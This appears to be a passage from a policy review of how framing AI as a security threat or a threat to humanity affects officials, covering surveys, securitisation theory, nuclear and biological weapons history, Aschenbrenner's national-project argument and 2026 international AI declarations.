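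The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect on the United States up to 2100 to be negative also rose, from 35% in 2022 to 55% in 2023. But support did not change significantly for any specific policy, such as stricter privacy rules or audits of hiring software. ChatGPT may have persuaded officials that AI needed rules without changing which rules they wanted. The surveys could also have missed changes in support, since each official answered only five of the 15 policy questions. That left roughly 170 answers per question in each survey, too few to reliably detect a change of less than about 11 percentage points.

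The surveys can't show that ChatGPT caused the increase in support for regulation, because the researchers questioned different people each year and officials had seen plenty of other news about AI by 2023. The results are also a poor guide to officials' views in late 2026, since they record reactions to the first popular chatbots.

In a small framing experiment, the surveys asked some officials to think about children born in their community today, some of whom might still be alive in 2100, before judging AI's effect over that period. These officials rated it 0.12 points more favourably on a five-point scale than the other officials did, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .13). In the 63-country climate experiment, even writing a letter to a future child, which takes far more effort than reading a two-sentence prompt, had only a small effect. The prompt for officials also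 mentioned no danger, so the result is weak evidence of how they would react to a warning.

### Reaching officials through the public

A frame can also influence officials indirectly, if it changes voters' opinions and officials then follow the voters. Smetana and colleagues tested the second step in *Atomic Responsiveness* (2025) by giving officials different information about public opinion. The participants were 103 British parliamentarians and 826 government employees in policy roles, 406 of them British and 420 American.

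Participants imagined advising the prime minister or president during fictional crises. In one, Iran had killed thousands of the country's troops in an attack that included chemical weapons, and the leader was choosing between a nuclear and a conventional response. Some participants read that 81% of the public supported a nuclear response, and others read that 81% opposed it.

| Response to the Iran crisis | Participants | Public opposed | Public in favour |
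|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to advise a nuclear strike | American employees | 34% | 57% |
| | British employees | 26% | 42% |
| | British parliamentarians | 19% | 35% |
| Thought their leader was likely to prefer a nuclear strike | American employees | 48% | 67% |
| | British employees | 37% | 59% |
| | British parliamentarians | 23% | 36% |

The effects on government employees were statistically significant. The effect on parliamentarians' own advice was about as large as the effect on British employees, but it was not quite significant (p = .054) because each group had only about 50 parliamentarians. Their expectations about the prime minister did not change significantly.

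Public opinion mattered less once an enemy had used nuclear weapons. In a scenario where North Korea had launched a nuclear attack, public support raised willingness to advise a nuclear response by only 9 to 11 points, and the effect was significant only among British employees. Officials may pay less attention to polls when they feel strong pressure from events.

These large effects came from an even larger difference in public opinion. Public support was 81% in one version and at most 19% in the other, and this gap of at least 62 points changed officials' advice by 16 to 23 points. The relationship probably isn't proportional, because officials might ignore a rise from 65% to 69% but notice when a minority becomes a majority. If it were proportional, a campaign that raised public support for a law by 4 points would raise officials' support by only 1 to 1.5 points.

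Most Americans already support AI regulation, so campaigners may gain more by telling officials about that support than by trying to increase it. Officials often misjudge what the public wants. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared surveys of 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public from 2004 to 2024, and found that elites thought the public more isolationist than it was. If officials similarly underestimate support for AI rules, an accurate poll could change their minds without any new framing. But even officials who know a law is popular have little reason to act quickly if few voters consider the issue important.

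*How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from New York University's research centre CSMaP, describes a study in which state legislators' agendas followed both their constituents and national politicians. Politically engaged partisans in their states had more influence than other constituents. A message that prompts a few committed people to write letters might therefore affect a legislature more than one that slightly changes the average answer in a poll.

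What the public discusses also seems to matter. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, used text analysis and statistical models of changes over time to study whether public discussion of AI influenced federal policymakers. Policymakers' attention to AI followed the public's only when the public was discussing economic aspects. In the email experiment, however, state legislators were as interested in ethics as in competition. Perhaps officials will read material on ethics that is sent to them, but respond to public discussion mainly when it concerns jobs and growth. The two studies covered different officials and outcomes, though, and policymakers' attention may follow the public's without being caused by it.

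### What national security professionals fear

In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute funded the work and has published a call to prohibit superintelligent AI unless scientists broadly agree it can be built safely. Of the respondents, 87% had served in the US government, some as generals or senior White House staff.

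The median respondent put the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years at 33%, and the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Only about a quarter saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and most put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%.

Many of these professionals evidently think people could lose control of AI without a catastrophe following, so security officials may find a warning about losing control more believable than one about extinction.

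The report emphasises that 61% of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. That figure covers only the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions, and includes 16% whose two answers fell in the same range. Only 45% of the 56, or about 25 people, clearly thought the risk exceeded their own limit.

Respondents agreed more about specific prohibitions. Almost all (96%) wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% thought AI should not control nuclear command systems on its own. Smaller majorities would prohibit AI from starting military action that could escalate a conflict between states (70%), carrying out cyber operations on its own (67%) or killing without human authorisation (56%), and 52% wanted to limit its use in mass surveillance.

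Most of these limits concern what governments do with AI, not what companies may build, so a security official could support all of them and still oppose a licensing law. In their written answers, some respondents wanted to put winning the competition first, while others wanted to spend more on measures like arms control. Even people who work on national security evidently draw different policy conclusions from the national security argument.

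Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited people through professional networks, and 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so people worried about AI may be overrepresented. The survey ended six days before OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face incident, so it can't show how that event affected officials. The researchers also did not compare different ways of describing the risk, so the survey shows what these professionals believe but not what would persuade them.

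### Are officials harder to persuade than voters?

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected experiments run on both political elites and the public. After he corrected for the number of comparisons, the two groups responded differently in only 19 of 162 cases, or 12%. This seems to justify using the public as a stand-in for officials.

But Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, point out that most of the treatments had no detectable effect on either group, which would make elites and the public look alike. After removing unsuitable comparisons and combining similar ones, they found only 28 effects that were statistically significant among the public. Elites responded differently in 12 of those 28 cases, or 43%. That figure may be too high, because selecting only the effects that were significant in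 one group tends to exaggerate its difference from the other. Still, it suggests that a message that works on voters could easily have a different effect on officials.

Officials may not know much more than voters. *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* found that legislators largely resembled the public in what they knew and how they learned. Their beliefs about the costs of proposals were inaccurate and biased, but improved when they received expert research. Across the two surveys of local officials, 54% did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI. This could make them receptive to new information, though perhaps only at first. *The expertise paradox* (2023) argues that expertise on a policy can make politicians less responsive to voters, so public opinion may influence officials less as they learn more about AI.

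Politicians and voters can also be similarly partisan. In five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, Curtis Bram found that all three groups were about equally willing to entrench their own party's power. On some issues, however, politicians are more divided than the public, as Kotz and colleagues found for climate change. Among local officials, Democrats and Republicans mostly expected similar effects from AI but disagreed about regulation. Describing the danger more vividly would do little to close that gap, because the disagreement is about the remedy.

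Lobbying is probably the largest difference between officials and the public. A legislator may hear from both a campaign group and an AI company before a vote, and the effects of the two messages could cancel out. Companies may also have an advantage when officials can't check technical claims. One respondent to the national security survey warned that the government's lack of expertise made policymakers too reliant on industry, which could then shape policy for profit.

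### Frames still to be tested on officials

The table lists the main ways of presenting AI and whether published experiments seem to have tested them on officials.

| How the message presents AI | Tested on | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Technological competition | State legislators | Clicks and webinar attendance |
| Ethical and social harm | State legislators | Clicks and webinar attendance |
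| A long future, with no danger mentioned | Local officials | Expected effect of AI up to 2100 |
| A threat of extinction or lost control | No known test | |
| A weapon for hostile states | No known test | |
| Companies' immoral conduct | No known test | |
| A Democratic or Republican cause | No known test | |

None of the three tests measured support for an AI law. Researchers could measure it by sending state legislators different arguments for the same bill and counting how many cosponsor it. Congress would be the more important audience for a federal law, but it has only 535 voting members. Even if all of them took part in a test of just two messages, the margin of error would be more than 8 percentage points, larger than most framing effects found among the public.

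## What kind of policy follows when states treat a technology as a security threat?

A government that regards AI as a security threat might make companies test their models. It might also classify the research, pay for a national project to build the technology first, or take emergency powers over data centres. So someone who wants action against a threat doesn't necessarily want regulation. Rivalry over national security helped defeat a plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, but national security was also a reason for the United States to give up biological weapons in 1969.

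### Protecting a nation or protecting humanity

Most securitisation concerns threats to one country. Macrosecuritisation is the claim that something threatens all of humanity. The great powers are the audience that has to accept this claim, because no world government can act on humanity's behalf.

In *Existential Security* (2020), Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, proposed a framework for security policy that would put humanity's survival first. In his 2023 dissertation, he tried to explain why states had repeatedly failed to act that way. According to the abstract in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he thought that leaders face two competing accounts of a dangerous technology. In one, the technology threatens everyone, so states should restrain themselves together. In the other, the threat is a rival who gets the technology first, so each state should try to get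 ahead. Macrosecuritisation, or treating the technology as a threat to all humanity, fails when leaders accept the second account and "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

According to Sears, which account prevails depends partly on how stable the distribution of power between states is, which domestic groups have the most influence, and what leaders believe about the threat.

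Sears defines macrosecuritisation as having failed if states do too little to reduce the danger. It would therefore be circular to argue that national securitisation is dangerous because it leads to "macrosecuritisation failure". The argument needs evidence that thinking in terms of national security causes states to respond weakly.

### The failed plan for atomic energy

Sears's first main case is the attempt to put atomic energy under international control. In January 1946 the United Nations created a commission to explore how to eliminate atomic weapons. That March, an American committee reporting to Dean Acheson of the State Department produced a plan for an international Atomic Development Authority, described in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Struggling with The Bomb* (2025). The authority would take over every technology involved in making bombs, while still allowing peaceful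 uses such as power generation.

The plan was attractive because it made cheating easier to spot. Only the authority could run uranium plants, so finding a national one would be enough to prove a violation. If countries ran their own, inspectors would have to work out whether each plant was secretly supplying a bomb programme.

The American delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented a revised plan to the commission on 14 June. He spoke of it as a matter of human survival, telling the delegates that they were there to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Lewis-Jones, 2025, *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*).

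Under the American plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order: states would first ban and destroy the weapons, then work out controls. Each side's proposal would have left the other with the greater risk during the transition. In July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was useless without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

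This fits Sears's argument fairly well, since both governments feared each other more than they feared the bomb. But it doesn't show that the national security narrative caused the failure, because leaders who have already decided to build a weapon will naturally cite national security to justify it. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, which summarises a 2026 article that builds on Sears's work, notes that President Harry Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. If so, a different framing in New York was unlikely to save the plan.

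The same summary offers a second explanation, based on timing. When scientists invented the bomb, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built alliances and military strategies around nuclear weapons, which made the weapons very hard to remove. However, *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) argues that existing studies do not adequately explain why attempts to frame nuclear weapons and climate change as threats to humanity have failed.

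### Why states agreed to ban biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, another of Sears's cases, is a harder test for his theory because the great powers did reach an agreement. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that states dismantled their own programmes for national security reasons before they negotiated the treaty. The United States wanted to keep the weapons from spreading to its adversaries.

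President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons were unpredictable on a battlefield, and poorer countries could afford to copy them. The United States therefore lost little by giving them up, and the same policy served both national security and the protection of humanity.

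Agreement between great powers does not guarantee that the danger falls. The treaty was only a partial success, since it did not provide for inspections and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing.

Here is a rough application of Sears's three conditions to the two historical cases and to AI.

| Condition | Atomic energy, 1946 | Biological weapons, 1969–72 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
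| Distribution of power | Unstable, since only the United States had the bomb | More stable, since both superpowers had large nuclear arsenals | Uncertain, since AI might change it |
| Influential groups at home | Many scientists wanted international control, but others wanted to keep the bomb | Few groups depended on the weapons | Some experts warn of catastrophe, while others warn of China |
| Leaders' beliefs | Truman half persuaded, Stalin apparently uninterested | Nixon saw little military use for the weapons | President Trump emphasises winning |

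By these conditions AI looks more like atomic energy, because it could give a large advantage to whoever leads. But a government that thinks it could lose control of its own AI has a selfish reason to hold back, one that did not apply to the atomic bomb.

Suppose two governments each value winning an AI race at 10, losing it at −10, joint restraint at 3 and a loss of control over AI at −100. If both race, each is equally likely to win. For simplicity, assume the chance of losing control is the same whether one country races or both do. If a government puts that chance at 2%, it will race even against a rival that will certainly hold back, because racing is worth 10 − 2 = 8 and restraint is worth only 3. If it puts the chance at 10%, racing against such a rival is worth 0, so it prefers restraint. But if it expects the rival to race, it will race too, because racing is worth −10 and holding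 back is worth −20.

In this example, convincing leaders that AI is dangerous makes an agreement possible, but each side also needs good evidence that the other is complying. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that this evidence will be difficult to get, because AI is harder to count than missiles or planes.

### Aschenbrenner's case for a national project

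In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded an AI investment firm, published the long essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the American government would take over the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its section *IV. The Project* compares this takeover with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. People mocked the physicist Leo Szilard's early warnings, but once most scientists thought a bomb was possible, the government considered the security need too great to stay out. Aschenbrenner expected the same to happen as evidence about AI accumulated.

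Aschenbrenner also thought the United States had to develop superintelligence first. If superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, he argued, a dictatorship that gets there first could dominate everyone else. He thought companies couldn't protect their models from spies on their own. He also argued that a lead of one or two years would give the United States time for safety, such as an extra six months to make the system reliable, whereas a lead of one or two months would not. Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner expected the government to absorb the leading labs by 2027 or 2028, and trusted American checks and balances to limit the power this would create.

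Critics reply that forecasting a race can help to start one, even if the forecast was false when it was made. Suppose Chinese leaders have no plan to rush to superintelligence, but American officials read that China will inevitably race and begin a secret crash programme. Chinese officials learn of it, conclude that superintelligence must be decisive, and start their own.

Governments have misjudged technology races before. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, when the United States was ahead. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it.

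Aschenbrenner defends his argument as a prediction. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to his essay, quotes him calling his main claim "descriptive". It accepts many of his premises, including that AI will be essential to military competition, but disputes that a government takeover must follow. But his essay was hardly neutral. He used the phrase "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times, and insisted that America must lead.

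It is hard to say how much Aschenbrenner's essay changed. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Silicon Valley had discussed such a project for years, and the essay brought the idea into the mainstream. But a national security commission already described AI as a contest with adversaries in 2019. The essay may have strengthened that view, or just expressed it well at the right time. By early December 2026, companies still ran the leading American labs and the White House had chosen voluntary commitments, but the date Aschenbrenner gave for a government takeover had not yet arrived.

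Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues more directly that the race defeats its own purpose. If superintelligence would be decisive, a state that is falling behind has a strong reason to attack before its rival finishes. Spies could also steal the model and erase the lead. Rendall and colleagues give some reasons to doubt that war would follow. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and would hesitate to attack a nuclear-armed country over what looks like harmless research.

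Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead can be used for safety is the part of his case most worth taking seriously, but it depends on leaders being willing to slow down when they are ahead. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent, because American scientists began it out of fear of a German bomb and it continued after it became clear that Germany did not have one.

### Who speaks for humanity?

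Hobson and Corry (2023) warn in *Existential security* that presenting AI as a threat to everyone also has dangers, though it might seem safer than a national security framing, which may lead to races. Somebody has to decide what humanity's interests are and which emergency measures they justify. The most powerful states are best placed to do this, and the result could be "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

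The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that some future invention might let small groups destroy civilisation. He considered worldwide surveillance as a way to prevent this. A threat to one country gives its government a reason to watch a particular enemy, but a possible threat to all humanity could give governments a reason to watch everyone indefinitely.

Hobson and Corry also doubt that governments can replace "the nation" with "humanity" and keep the rest of security policy unchanged. Modern security institutions developed to defend states against other states, and they may remain secretive and suspicious of outsiders even when the aim is to protect humanity. With AI, a few countries might forbid everyone else to train powerful models while continuing to train their own. The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons created a similar division between five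 recognised nuclear powers and the rest.

These are good reasons to ask who would control an AI agreement and who could challenge its decisions, but they don't show that the danger is imaginary or that having no agreement would be fairer. Without one, a handful of companies and the governments that host them make the decisions. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk and found that few considered the power of large technology companies.

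### Would the language of risk work better?

In the journal *Revista de Estudios Sociales*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend treating AI as a risk to manage instead of a threat to defeat. A threat is a direct danger, often from an identifiable enemy, while a risk is a set of conditions that might lead to harm later. The table applies their distinction to AI.

| How a government treats AI | What it worries about | What it is likely to do |
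|---|---|---|
| As a threat | A rival state, or AI that could soon escape control | Take exceptional measures, such as secrecy, a crash programme or a ban |
| As a risk | Conditions that could lead to harm | Take precautions, such as testing, monitoring and safety margins |
| As ordinary politics | Costs and benefits for different groups | Trade safety against other goals |

One study analysed 25 texts about AI from American government bodies, scientific organisations and the press. In the 2019 report by the national security commission, 10.7% of the labels concerned militarisation and 3.3% concerned regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 1.6% concerned militarisation and 20.3% concerned regulation.

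This shows that the two ways of talking occur in different places, but not that either produces a particular policy. An executive order tells agencies what to do, so it will mention regulation often regardless of what its drafters fear. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells themselves suggest that an institution's role shapes its language.

Governments can regulate a good deal without declaring an emergency. Biden's order required companies to report how they trained and tested their largest models, and governments already make similar demands of drug and aircraft manufacturers. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that government registration, monitoring and control of all AI above a certain level would probably require securitisation first. Talk of risk may therefore suit a modest licensing law better than an international halt. It also has its own drawback, because people may come to see permanent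 insecurity, and the monitoring that goes with it, as normal.

The claim that risk management is more sustainable is plausible but unproven. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

### What security language can achieve

Defenders of security language can argue that it helps governments act quickly. The Manhattan Project began in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. Few ordinary programmes get as much money or presidential attention as it did. A government can also direct its own security agencies more easily than it can negotiate with dozens of other governments, so national action may be a realistic first step towards an international agreement, as it was with biological weapons.

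Some national measures also protect other countries. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that a government worried about terrorists using AI to design a biological weapon might make companies limit what their models can do in biology. This would make people safer everywhere. Rules that stop China from stealing American models would also make it harder for criminals to get them.

Security arguments can cover losing control of AI too. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists this among the threats to national security, alongside terrorism and competition between states. It combines measures to stop dangerous AI from spreading with measures to keep the United States competitive. Lewis-Jones, who writes about nuclear weapons, goes further and argues that protecting humanity will succeed only if states see it as part of their own national security. Sears advises almost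 the opposite, though the two could agree that leaders have to believe the technology itself endangers their country.

But security language can just as easily lead governments to build a dangerous technology as to restrain it. In the Manhattan Project, a frightened government acted quickly to build the atomic bomb. Companies can also use security language to ask for fewer rules. In 2025 Amazon told the American government that policies promoting "technological dynamism and open markets" best served national security. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* calls the link between AI leadership and national security a "nearly irresistible" argument against regulation. That overstates the argument's influence on the public, since many voters want stricter rules even at some cost to America's lead, but it may be a more accurate description of policymakers in Washington.

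A campaigner who uses security language therefore needs to specify the exact danger and what the government should do about it. "AI is a national security threat" can justify a crash programme to develop AI as well as it can justify safety tests. It is much harder to argue for racing from a claim like "Terrorists could use this model to make a virus, so the company must test it before release."

### International declarations in 2026

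Sears's theory predicts that as long as the United States and China treat AI as a contest, appeals on behalf of humanity will produce either weak agreements or agreements without those two countries. Three initiatives in November 2026 broadly fit this prediction.

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

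Two weeks later, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks among the compact's aims.

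In demanding that humans keep control of AI, Burnham presents humanity as what needs protecting. Trump instead treated AI as a contest. Rendall and colleagues note that he declared in September, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

A change of president explains the American refusal to sign the Paris statement on AI at least as well as great-power rivalry does. The United States and China were already competing over AI in November 2023, when both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In February 2025, after Trump had taken office, China signed the Paris statement and the United States did not. Trump also prefers voluntary rules at home, and might have rejected the statement even if China had no AI industry.

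The Paris Call is also a poor example of failed macrosecuritisation because it was hardly an attempt at it. Outside testing and incident alerts are ordinary risk management, which countries can begin without the great powers. Guterres and Burnham had only made proposals, so it is too early to call either proposal a failure.

The G20 talks should be a better test of Sears's theory, since the United States and China are both members. The theory will need revising if the two countries accept independent checks on their most advanced systems while still regarding each other as rivals. Another statement of principles will prove little, because they signed one in 2023 and went on competing.
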